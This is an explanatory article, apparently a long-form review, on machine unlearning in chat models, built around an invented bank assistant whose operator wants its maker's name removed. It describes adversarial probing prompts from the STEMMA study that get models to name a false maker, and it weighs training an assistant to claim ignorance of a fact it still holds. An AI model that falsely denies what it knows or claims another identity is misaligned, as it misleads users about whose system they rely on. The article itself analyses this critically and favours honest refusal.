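# Machine unlearning in chat models: removing sensitive information from dialogue responses

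## What it means for a chat model to unlearn a fact

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer gives out chosen information but keeps its other abilities. Researchers first studied it in recommendation engines, malware detectors and image classifiers, and later in language models, including the chat models behind today's assistants. The information to be removed may be a private person's address, a copyrighted passage, or something about the assistant itself.

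In an invented case of the last kind, a company called Fenwick Labs builds an assistant, Orla, which is affiliated with the Northgate Institute. A bank licenses Orla and puts it on its website under another name. When a customer asks who built the assistant, it answers "Fenwick Labs", a reply the model gives with probability 0.90. The bank doesn't want the assistant to reveal this. Unlearning would have to lower that probability without making the assistant's answers about mortgages worse. Whether a low probability means that the fact is gone from the model is a separate and harder question.

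### How the answer comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a conversation $x$ is therefore a product:

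$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Suppose that "Fenwick Labs" splits into the tokens "Fen", "wick" and "Labs", with probabilities 0.92, 0.99 and 0.99, whose product is about 0.90. Most of the uncertainty is in the first token, since the other two are almost certain once the model has produced "Fen". The remaining 0.10 covers every other possible reply, including longer sentences that also name Fenwick Labs, so at least 90% of replies reveal the maker, and probably more.

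The weights come from training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically conversations, and turns a general text predictor into a model that answers questions. Orla's reply about its maker could come from either stage.

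The model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions from the developer or the operator (here, the bank). User and assistant turns then alternate, separated by special markers. The sequence ends just after a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Chatting does not change the weights. An earlier message influences a later reply only because the software includes it again in $x$. Likewise, the bank's system prompt, which gives Orla its other name, changes $x$ but leaves $\theta$ as Fenwick Labs trained it.

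### Why deleting the record leaves the fact

The bank also keeps a log of the conversation in a database, where an engineer can find the entry and delete it. But if Fenwick Labs has already fine-tuned Orla on the log, deleting the entry does not undo that training. Zenglin Shi, who works on unlearning at Hefei University of Technology, gave the example of a birthday when speaking to 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (roughly, "After you delete the chat log, has the model really forgotten?"). Training on a chat can teach a model to connect a person with a date. That connection is stored in the weights, and the model may produce the date in a new conversation after the user has deleted the old one.

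The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, which represent statistical relationships and usually contain no records that anyone could isolate. Shi adds that the facts a model should lose and the abilities it should keep may depend on some of the same parameters, so a change aimed at one can damage the other.

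The problem is older than chat models. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang describe a colleague who lent a laptop to a friend, who used it to search for the television show *Jeopardy!* The colleague deleted the search record but kept getting news about the show, because the recommendation system had already learned from the search.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because many assistants now look things up in document stores or keep a memory of past sessions. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that such stores can bring a fact back after a developer has changed the weights. If the bank's help pages mention Fenwick Labs and the software pastes them into the conversation, Orla can repeat the name even if the unlearning worked.

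### Three models and two sets of questions

Work on unlearning compares three models. The original model is the chat model before anyone intervenes, the one that answers "Fenwick Labs" with probability 0.90. The unlearned model is what comes out after someone applies an unlearning method to it. The reference model is mostly hypothetical: the model the developer would have had after training from the start without the sensitive data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write $p_0$, $p_u$ and $p^*$ for the output probabilities of the three and define the task as finding

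$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities lie and $\mathcal{P}$ contains whatever a given method is able to produce. The target, in other words, is resemblance to the reference model. That is not the same as driving the probability of "Fenwick Labs" to zero. A model that had never met the name in connection with Orla would still give the reply some tiny probability, as it does to every string of tokens, and an unlearned model that matched this value would have done all that the definition asks.

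Exact unlearning is a stricter standard. Training involves randomness, so the same data can yield many slightly different sets of weights. Exact unlearning requires a procedure that produces weights with the same distribution as retraining would. Xu and colleagues note that agreement on a finite list of test questions does not establish this.

The forget set holds questions and answers containing the information to be removed. For Orla, it would include "Fenwick Labs" as the answer to "Who built you?" and "Northgate Institute" as the answer to a question about affiliation. In older work, the forget set was a portion of the training data, and the definition of the reference model still assumes that someone could identify that portion. For a chat model, nobody may know which documents taught it the fact, so the forget set instead uses questions and answers that elicit the fact.

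The retain set holds questions on which the model should behave as it did before unlearning, such as how to report a lost card, what a fixed-rate mortgage is, and perhaps who built some other well-known assistant. Utility is how well the unlearned model answers everything outside the forget set. The definition of unlearning includes utility because a model too broken to answer anything would also leak nothing, and would score very well on a test that measured only leaks. Shi's team applied an existing unlearning method to a model that handles both text and images. When they asked which city a certain person lived in, the model repeated a single word over and over, and it gave the same word when asked for the hair colour of a person in a photograph.

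Even with these terms defined, it is not always clear what the reference model would do. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, asks what a language model should take Joe Biden to be, if not a politician. Similarly, if Orla had never seen its maker's name, it might call itself an AI assistant without naming a company, or it might confidently name some other company. Both answers fit the definition, but the bank would certainly prefer one of them. The scope of unlearning is also a choice. Orla could lose only the link between itself and Fenwick Labs and still be able to describe the company to a customer who asks, or it could lose both the link and its knowledge of the company.

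### Suppression and removal

Suppose Fenwick Labs tries two methods, and both models decline to say who built them. A tester then tells each model that its maker is one of four companies and asks it to choose. Over many trials, with the order of the options shuffled, one model picks Fenwick Labs about a quarter of the time, as it would by guessing, while the other picks it nearly every time.

The second model shows suppression, because it no longer states the fact but the fact can still be recovered from it. Removal means that nobody can recover the fact from the model by any means tested. The first model has passed one such test. A better test may later recover a fact that had counted as removed, which would make it a case of suppression, and no result so far rules this out for large chat models in general.

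Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intend. Some methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge itself, while others restrict only the output, so the model may still encode the knowledge. Their survey also reviews evidence that many methods designed to remove knowledge behave in practice like those that only restrict output. Shi warns that a model that replies "I don't know" may only have learned to refuse, and Xu and colleagues likewise hold that refusal alone does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

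How much this matters depends on who wants the fact removed and why. The bank mostly wants to keep ordinary customers from hearing the name, so suppression that holds up under ordinary questions may be enough. A woman whose home address is in the weights has reason to want more than that, because the person looking for her may try many phrasings.

### Why developers rarely retrain

Retraining without the sensitive data would produce the reference model itself, leaving no dispute about removal, but it takes a lot of computation. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) estimates that retraining on a cleaned dataset would take roughly 900 days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 0.001 of a day, or a minute and a half, for unlearning. The largest model in the paper had 2.7 billion weights, which is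 small by current standards, and every new removal request would mean retraining again.

Besides the cost, someone has to find all the text to leave out of the training data. Liu compares the job to finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. Fenwick Labs could easily delete its own product pages from the training data, but the link to Orla would remain in news reports, forum posts and transcripts that users have pasted online.

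Liu describes a scheme called SISA that reduces the compute needed for retraining. It splits the training data into $N$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their outputs. A deletion request affects only one part, so the developer retrains one model with about $1/N$ of the compute of full retraining, and the procedure proves that the data no longer contributes. The drawback is that large models owe much of their ability to being trained on all the data together. Liu also makes the more practical suggestion that developers, who replace their models regularly anyway, could collect requests and honour them all in the next training run, though a person whose address is leaking now may have to wait a long time.

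### Where the idea comes from

Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015 as part of a proposal for "forgetting systems" that would track everything derived from a piece of data and undo it on request. Their technique works for learning algorithms that use the data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for instance, uses a count of the spam messages that contain the word "prize", and removing one of those messages from the filter only requires subtracting one from the count. For a malware detector called Zozzle, retraining took over a day, while their method took less than a second. A neural network has no such sums, because each adjustment to its weights depends on all the adjustments before it.

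Later work on neural networks dealt mostly with making image classifiers forget a whole class, such as cats. In 2023, Jang and colleagues applied the idea to particular passages of text in language models. They ran the training objective in reverse on 32 passages at a time. In the 2.7-billion-weight model, a score for how much of the passages an attacker could extract fell from 70.4% to 1.6%, while average accuracy on nine standard tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. But the smallest model, with 125 million weights, dropped from 9.4 to 2.6 on dialogue tasks. They had no reference model, so they counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. Part of their motivation was a 2021 lawsuit in South Korea over Iruda, a chatbot that had given out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers.

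### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand that an organisation delete their personal data. Ren and colleagues summarise the right as applying when the organisation no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has stressed that the right is not absolute. Liu observes that it was quite workable for services that keep data in orderly form, such as search engines, which can remove links, and that its drafters did not have machine learning in mind.

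Whether the GDPR's right to erasure applies to a model itself depends on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB's 2024 opinion says authorities must judge this case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This standard is much closer to removal than to suppression. A model that refuses to give an address but can be made to reveal it with moderate effort would fail.

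In July 2026 the EDPB gave more practical guidance in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October. The board concedes that, with present techniques, personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. Where a system outputs especially protected data, such as details of someone's health, the board calls for immediate measures like stronger output filters or blocks on certain prompts, and for developers to consider unlearning in the longer term. It adds that unlearning might one day replace filters or retraining if algorithms can guarantee deletion, but it does not suggest that any current method can.

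EU law may change. According to *AI* (2026) by noyb, a privacy campaign group that fiercely opposes the change, the EU's member states approved a text on 21 October 2026 under which processing personal data "in the context of AI" would generally be lawful. If it became law, fewer people could base an erasure request on unlawful processing, although the text still refers to the existing right to object. Meanwhile, national regulators are trying to keep some data from entering model weights. The Irish Data Protection Commission announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages.

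None of this helps the bank, because Article 17 protects people, and Fenwick Labs and the Northgate Institute are organisations. The bank's wish to keep them out of Orla's answers is commercial. Article 17 would be relevant if a customer asked who had led the work on Orla and the assistant named an engineer.

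## The assistant's own name and maker as the sensitive fact

Orla cannot look up which company trained it. When it names a company in a reply, the name may come from the conversation text or from its weights. Anyone who wants to keep the name out of replies first has to find out which source it comes from.

### Where an assistant gets its name

The most direct source of the assistant's name and maker is the system prompt. If it states that the assistant is Orla, version 3, by Fenwick Labs, the model only has to repeat this. Some details seem to come only from there. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with no system prompt, which AI model they thought they were, and let them give several guesses with a probability for each. The models named their family, Claude or ChatGPT, but could not tell their tier within it (Haiku, Sonnet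 or Opus for Anthropic) or their version, such as Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5. In an ordinary chat interface, the system prompt gives them this information.

Variengien, who describes these as quick experimental results, also gave models access to the web and let them write code to test their own abilities. This barely changed what they believed about themselves, and most of the change came from models that worked out when their training data ended and assumed they must be a later model. If Orla is like these models, a bank that wants to hide only the version number can leave it out of the system prompt. Hiding the maker takes more than leaving its name out of the prompt, because the name is also in the weights.

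The second source is fine-tuning on identity questions. A developer writes a modest number of questions, such as "Who are you?", "Which company made you?" and "Are you ChatGPT?", and pairs each with the desired answer. Open-source tools have made this routine. LLaMA-Factory, a widely used fine-tuning package, includes a small file of such questions, with blanks in the answers for the names of the assistant and its author. A similar tool, ms-swift from Alibaba's ModelScope platform, offers a "self-cognition" dataset, and its introductory example mixes the identity questions with general instructions, which act as a kind of retain set.

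A small set is enough because of how training works. For each example, fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the token "Fen" has a probability of 0.001 after "Who built you?". It contributes about 6.9 to the loss at first, but only 0.08 once its probability reaches 0.92. Training raises the token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push is nearly at full strength at the start and weak by the end. Since all the examples have much the same answer, they push in the same direction. The model learns to reply confidently to questions that resemble the examples, but how it will answer other questions is less certain.

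The third source is text by or about other models. The web contains many transcripts in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, and pretraining on them teaches a model that assistants introduce themselves this way. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the replies of another (the teacher), can have a similar effect if some of those replies include the teacher's name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, a study by Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), attributes these mistaken introductions mainly to poor fine-tuning. A model has no built-in awareness of what it is, so unless fine-tuning teaches it to distinguish itself from other models, it may repeat patterns from pretraining.

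The format of the conversation also affects how a model talks about itself. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight open models with and without the chat template, the special markers that separate user and assistant turns. With the template, the models produced more disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases like "I feel". In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) that controlled the disclaimers, and adding it brought them back without the template. The experiment was about tone rather than names, and the largest model had only 9 billion weights, but the result is a reason to test Orla's self-identification in the same format the bank's website uses.

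### Models that give someone else's name

In 2024, a chat model naming the wrong maker was mostly a curiosity. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user who wanted technical details to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied rebranding ChatGPT and blamed training data that many companies share. Google's Gemini Pro identified itself as a Baidu model when users asked in Chinese. Li and colleagues tested 27 models and found what they called identity confusion in seven.

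Li and colleagues tested whether the confused models were copies by comparing their outputs with those of other models. Versions of the same model tend to produce similar text, but the confused models' text differed clearly from that of the models they claimed to be. The researchers concluded that the false names were hallucinations, meaning confident statements with no basis. The comparison rules out simple rebranding fairly well, but it is weaker evidence against distillation, because a student model could pick up a name from a small share of its training examples and still write quite differently from its teacher.

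A more recent test covers newer models and uses prompts designed to be more confusing. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, wrote 12 prompts that raise the question indirectly and tested 16 models with them. In one, the user imagines a museum exhibit about the model fifty years from now and asks how the label "This creation was developed by" would continue. In another, the user has forgotten which AI service to claim on expenses. Most of the prompts came with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which contains no name for the model to copy.

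Each conversation involved three further roles, all played by Google's Gemini models. A prober asked the question, and a reviewer decided whether the reply was evasive. If it was, the prober could ask up to three follow-ups, the last of them quite direct. A judge then compared the whole conversation with a list of true facts about the model and gave one of four verdicts. Models that accept images were tested on all twelve prompts, with ten conversations per prompt, for a total of 120. Text-only models skipped the three prompts that contained pictures, so they had 90.

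If the judge gave verdict $k$ in $n(k)$ conversations, the two scores are

$$\text{strict} = \frac{n(1)}{n(-1)+n(0)+n(1)+n(2)}, \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{n(1)+n(2)}{n(-1)+n(0)+n(1)+n(2)}$$

Krishna and Jain call both of them attack success rates, a name that is easy to misread. The table below applies their rules to replies Orla might give.

| Orla's reply | Verdict | Raises the strict score | Raises the lenient score | Gives away the maker |
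|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fenwick Labs built me." | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| "OpenAI built me." | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "If I had to guess, I'd say OpenAI." | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| "I can't discuss who built me." | −1 | No | No | No |

The attack succeeds when the model names the wrong maker. Orla would score 0% if it answered "Fenwick Labs" in every conversation, and also if it declined every time. The bank would see these as opposite results. A leak rate, which measures how often the model discloses the true name, would distinguish them, but STEMMA does not report one.

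It reports that MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of its conversations, or 96% on the lenient score. The corresponding figures were 74% and 92% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, and 66% and 81% for Step-3.5-Flash. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B scored close to zero.

Newer versions often did much better. The strict score fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. MiniMax's fell by 20 points between versions. These drops are too large to be due to chance. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the later versions more firmly on their identity, though they did not check this. If they are right, developers can largely train away a false name, at least for a given set of prompts.

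The exact percentages may not be reliable. No human labelled the conversations, and when the researchers checked some of the judge's verdicts, they found that it did not consistently distinguish direct from indirect claims, which is the difference between the two scores. Some prompts also invite fiction. A model that has agreed to help a film detective identify a culprit may name OpenAI because the story needs a famous company. The comparison between models is also uneven, because one of the three most effective prompts used a picture, which text-only models never saw. Krishna and Jain suspect that distillation is the cause but describe their evidence as correlational.

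Together, these results make a chatbot's account of its identity weak evidence of which model is running. An assistant that calls itself Qwen might be Qwen, another company's model built from Qwen's weights, or a model with no connection to Qwen beyond some text in its training data. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, and Rai (2026) reported in *Fortune* that more than 300,000 models derived from them exist. A Qwen model may also fail to identify itself as Qwen. In STEMMA, Qwen3.5-Plus usually named the wrong company as its maker.

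### How a maker's name differs from a postcode

Suppose Orla's weights also contain a stranger's postcode. Very little else depends on it, so a model that lost the postcode, and everything else it could connect with that person's address, would answer almost every other question as before. If someone asked for the postcode, "I don't know" would be a natural reply and the right one.

Customers may have ordinary reasons to ask the bank's assistant about Fenwick Labs, which is a company with products, competitors and perhaps a share price. The model should probably still be able to answer "Who makes Orla?", too, because the answer is public and reveals nothing about the bank unless the assistant also says that it is Orla. The bank only needs the model to lose the link between that knowledge and the word "you". But "Who makes Orla?" and "Who made you?" share most of their answer, so training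 that lowers the probability of "Fenwick Labs" after one may well lower it after the other.

Then there is the matter of what the model says instead. Probabilities have to add up to one, so whatever "Fenwick Labs" loses, other replies gain. Take the 0.10 that Orla's original model leaves for other replies, and suppose that 0.04 of it goes to naming a better-known AI company, 0.03 to "I'm the bank's assistant" and 0.03 to everything else. An unlearning method now cuts "Fenwick Labs" from 0.90 to 0.01. If the other replies keep their proportions, each of them becomes 9.9 times as likely:

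$$0.04 \times \frac{0.99}{0.10} \approx 0.40, \qquad 0.03 \times \frac{0.99}{0.10} \approx 0.30$$

Two customers in five would now hear that some other company had built the assistant, even though the leak rate would look excellent. Real training would not keep the proportions exactly, so the figure could be lower or higher. STEMMA suggests the worry is realistic, because the models gave the names of the companies that would have appeared most often in their training text about AI.

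The reference model gives a rough idea of what the assistant should say instead of the postcode, but hardly any idea of what it should say about its identity, because the reference model might also name another company.

A model can also reveal a name without being asked for it. When Spark sent a user to OpenAI's page, the link revealed as much as a sentence would have. People outside the company can also collect technical clues. In August 2026 an unnamed provider released a model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attempts to identify it. The leading theory was that it came from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had tested an earlier model anonymously, while an analysis of Ox Alpha's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) pointed to Microsoft. Both theories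 soon looked weaker. Even so, training a model on "Who are you?" would not remove the clues in its tokenizer.

### Why an operator would want the name gone

The most obvious reason is branding. The bank has given the assistant a name of its own and doesn't want it to mention another company to customers. The bank may also want to change suppliers without customers noticing, or to keep competitors from learning which model it uses. A known model is also slightly easier to attack, because attackers can practise on another copy.

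Sometimes the identity of a model's supplier is itself embarrassing. In September 2026, the website of the Federal Register, where the US government publishes proposed regulations, had a search tool that ran on Qwen. The FBI had just accused Qwen's developer, Alibaba, of "malicious" copying of Anthropic's technology, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026). InternetUA's *Урядовий сайт США використовував китайський ШІ* (2026) (roughly, "US government website used Chinese AI"), which credits Reuters, reports that the tool went offline on 16 September, around the time the first social media posts about it appeared. Experts thought the tool probably posed no direct threat to national security, but the president of a technology think tank called the affair one of the most absurd things they had ever seen.

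Developers can also have reasons to remove what a model says about its name or maker. A company that tests a model anonymously, as Ox Alpha's provider did, gets opinions from people who don't know whose work they are judging. Other developers want to correct a model that claims to be ChatGPT only because it learned from ChatGPT transcripts, and removing that claim makes the model more accurate. They may use the same training methods that the bank would use to hide a true name.

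### Does this deceive the user?

People who use a chatbot have some interest in knowing whose it is. Knowing the maker can help them learn where their messages go, which known faults to watch for and which company to be wary of. For example, while developers were guessing who had made Ox Alpha, its listing stated that the unidentified provider kept their prompts and the model's replies. In the Federal Register case, better concealment would have spared the agency some embarrassment, but it would also have kept citizens from finding out something that many of them evidently wanted to know.

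Li and colleagues surveyed users about identity confusion, in which a model names the wrong maker, and found that it damaged trust more than logical errors or inconsistent answers did, especially in education and professional work. Over 49% expressed disappointment with the developers. The survey is good evidence that people mind hearing a false name, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to a polite refusal to give one.

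That difference matters when a customer sincerely asks Orla who built it. If Orla truthfully replies "I can't share which company's model I run on", the customer knows there is something to find out and can ask the bank or go elsewhere. The reply "OpenAI built me" is false regardless of what the weights contain, and the customer who hears it has no reason to keep looking.

Whether "I don't know who built me" is true depends on how well the unlearning worked. The reply would be accurate if the information had been removed from the model, but false if it had only been suppressed. Even if the reply were accurate, the bank would have paid to make its assistant ignorant, and the customer might reasonably conclude that nobody involved knows the answer, when it is in the bank's contract with Fenwick Labs. A critic could therefore argue for training the assistant to give a plain refusal, even if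 removal were possible. That seems to me the more honest choice, and the bank would lose little by agreeing to it.

Published rules for models make roughly the same distinction. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, lets operators give Claude another name and personality and have it decline to reveal which model a product uses. In the January 2026 version, Claude should not actively deny being Claude or imply that it is some other model, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A bank that deployed Claude could therefore have it refuse to say which model it is, but could not have it claim to be a different one.

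OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Read literally, this counts against a model answering "I don't know" when it has the fact, but allows it to answer "I can't say". Developers can direct their own applications, but only within limits that OpenAI sets.

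Licences for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are more about crediting the developer than being honest with users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires businesses whose products contain the model to display "Built with Llama" prominently, but the notice may go on a website, on an about page or in the product's documentation. The clause does not require the assistant to mention Llama in conversation. The licence for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is stricter for large businesses. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must show the name "Kimi K2" prominently in its user interface. An operator over either threshold could still train its assistant to decline to name the model, though the name would be on the same screen. Many Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who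 distributes the weights to keep the copyright notices but does not require a business that only runs a chatbot on them to tell its users which model it uses.

Operators argue that this kind of confidentiality is normal. Banks don't usually tell customers which company wrote their fraud-detection software, and a customer who gets bad mortgage advice has a complaint against the bank, whoever trained the model. Many people also know that businesses put their own names on other companies' models, so a persona on a bank's website misleads fewer people than it once would have.

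This seems right for Orla, as long as the assistant declines to answer and doesn't make anything up. It is less convincing when the user has no accountable party to turn to, as with Ox Alpha, or when the operator is a public body whose choice of supplier is a political question. In all of these cases, the chatbot is a poor place for the disclosure, because encouraging a model to talk about itself would not inform users any better if it claims a false identity in most of its conversations. A written notice is better because it can be checked and corrected. EU data protection law already requires the bank to tell customers who receives their personal data, which would include Fenwick Labs if it processes the chats, although the bank may name a category of recipient instead of the company.

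## Why conversation suits unlearning, and how the forget set is built

If Fenwick Labs agrees to the bank's request to take its name out of Orla's replies, someone there has to turn that request into specific questions and answers for a training run. This is easier with a chat model than with most other models, though harder than it first looks.

### What the dialogue format offers

In a conversation, the sensitive fact usually comes as a short answer to a recognisable question. When a customer asks Orla who built it, three tokens reveal the maker, so training can target the probability of those tokens after that question. Song lyrics are much harder to isolate. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) searched a training corpus for "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found fragments in at least 147 documents. It lists a Python file and a sandwich review among the places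 where such lines appear. But Orla may also name its maker unprompted, for instance when signing an email it drafts, and a forget set made of questions will miss that case unless someone thinks to include it.

Fenwick Labs can also write the training pairs without going back to the original training data, because it writes the question and the original model supplies the answer. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a scoring model to pick out the conversations to unlearn, and treats whether they were ever in the training data as secondary. Requests from the public already take a similar form. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how people can ask the company to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. Writing the pairs this way does require guessing what the model has learned,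 and a wrong guess does damage.

A chat model can also decline to answer. An image classifier that has unlearned the category "cat" must still give a cat picture some label, whereas people are used to assistants saying they can't help. *Learning to Refuse* (2024), whose test uses questions about 2,492 real people, treats refusal as the desired reply about anyone who wants protection. However, making the true answer unlikely doesn't by itself make a model refuse. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked several unlearned models about a well-known incident in Britney Spears's life. Some produced gibberish, and one invented a more damaging scandal.

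Finally, anyone can check the result by asking the model about the removed information. The bank could do this on its own website, without access to the weights or a reference model. However, the check covers only the wordings the tester tries, and customers will use others.

### One fact, endless wordings

One prompt that Krishna and Jain used to test self-identification describes a "supply chain of intelligence" and asks "engineers from which building" created the model. It asks for the same fact as "Who built you?" but uses almost none of the same words. Unlearning often fails on much simpler changes to a question. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes a deliberately weak adversary who can only send simple questions in various formats, and finds that existing methods struggle even under this assumption. Chen and colleagues found that unlearning a fact in one format,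 such as sentence completion, generally did not carry over to another, such as question answering, though varying the format in training helped.

Peleg and colleagues measured this problem with a test called SUITE. For each topic, such as the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, they listed 25 facts and asked for each in three ways. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, for example how many seconds after liftoff *Challenger* broke apart. A reverse question supplies the fact and asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question replaces the name with a description like "the disaster of January 1986". Each question came in fifteen wordings, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them elicited it.

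That rule is demanding. If Orla leaked its maker in 1% of replies to each of 45 wordings, and the leaks were independent, a tester who tried every wording once would see the name at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{45} \approx 0.36$. In practice, leaks aren't independent, because a model that fails on one reverse question will probably fail on others. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to make sensitive answers less likely, with a push that weakens as they become unlikely. After NPO training on a narrower set of questions, a model still gave 16% of the facts in reply to direct questions and 92% in reply to reverse questions.

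Earlier turns add to the difficulty. A customer who has spent ten minutes discussing AI companies may get a different answer from one who opens with "Who built you?" Pan and Wang (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* that most tests have used single questions, so the effect of earlier turns is largely unexamined. Peleg and colleagues examine it to a small extent by putting three other questions about the topic before each test question.

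When the conversation supplies a forgotten fact, the model should use it. If a customer pastes in a news story about Fenwick Labs and asks who built Orla according to the story, Orla should answer from the text. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tested three unlearning methods on questions of this kind, and all three made models worse at using a forgotten fact given in the prompt. A forget set that contains only questions without such context may therefore teach Orla to avoid the name even when it should repeat it.

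### The experiment nobody seems to have published

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to use an assistant's own name, developer and affiliation as its forget set. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with more than 5,300 prompts about 20 brands, including Google and Microsoft, and a separate forget set of over 2,000, mostly questions like "Who founded Audi?" But the four models tested came from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, so none had to forget its own developer. The work is still useful to Fenwick Labs as a warning that a description can identify a brand without naming it. A contoured bottle with a red label is enough to identify Coca-Cola, and "a small lab that works with the Northgate Institute" might be enough to identify Fenwick.

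Another closely related paper, *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), describes attempts to remove habits such as flattery and rudeness. One trial used NPO on a model's rude replies. A score for how much of those replies could still be extracted fell from 0.219 to 0.042, but a 100-point score for how much of the rudeness had been removed rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, mostly because the model was still rude in other ways. Orla's account of itself is partly a fact and partly a habit of this kind, because identity fine-tuning teaches it a way of introducing itself.

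The evidence relevant to Orla therefore comes from forget sets made up of historical events, web text, song lyrics, and facts about real and invented people. Some of it should carry over because the training methods are the same. But a person's birthday may appear in only a handful of documents, while identity fine-tuning trains the model on many near-identical examples containing its maker's name. A reasonable guess is that the name will be harder to remove without side effects, but nobody has shown this.

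### Listing the facts and writing the questions

The aim is still for Orla to lose only its link to Fenwick Labs. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) calls this instance-level unlearning, in contrast to entity-level unlearning, which erases everything about the target.

The list of facts has three entries: the assistant's name is Orla, its developer is Fenwick Labs, and it is affiliated with the Northgate Institute. A typical introduction contains all three, but listing them separately helps because the original model may not have learned them equally well. Fenwick Labs should ask the original model for each fact several times, without a system prompt that reveals the answer. If Orla never mentions the institute, that fact doesn't belong in the forget set. *Learning to Refuse* similarly checks whom a model has memorised before choosing whom it should forget.

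A direct question about the developer is "Who built you?" and a reverse one is "Fenwick Labs makes an assistant. Is that you?" An indirect one might be "In which city does the company that trained you have its office?", since the answer could identify the company. Peleg and colleagues trained only on direct and reverse questions and kept indirect ones for testing. They also had one model write the training variants and another write the test variants, so that an unlearned model couldn't pass by recognising a style. With fifteen wordings of each type, Orla's three facts would give 90 training questions.

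*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), which has the model produce its own forget set from memory, follows a common rule that every question must include the target's name and no pronouns. That rule makes sense when the target is a novelist, but it needs reversing here because Orla's customers will say "you" and may never have heard the name Orla.

The questions also need to appear under different system prompts. In work on personas, Li and colleagues combined 150 questions with five system prompts for training, then tested on 50 new questions with five differently worded system prompts. Fenwick Labs could do the same with the bank's system prompt, a blank one and a few that other operators might write.

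This extra work seems to help some unlearning methods but not all. Peleg and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-weight model on the narrower question set and on SUITE, then measured the share of *Challenger* facts that at least one wording still brought out. With NPO, the share fell from 96% with the narrower set to 12% with SUITE, while accuracy on the retain questions hardly changed (40.8% and 39.8%, against 51.1% for the original model). With representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text, the share was 100% with both sets.

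### Marking the sensitive words

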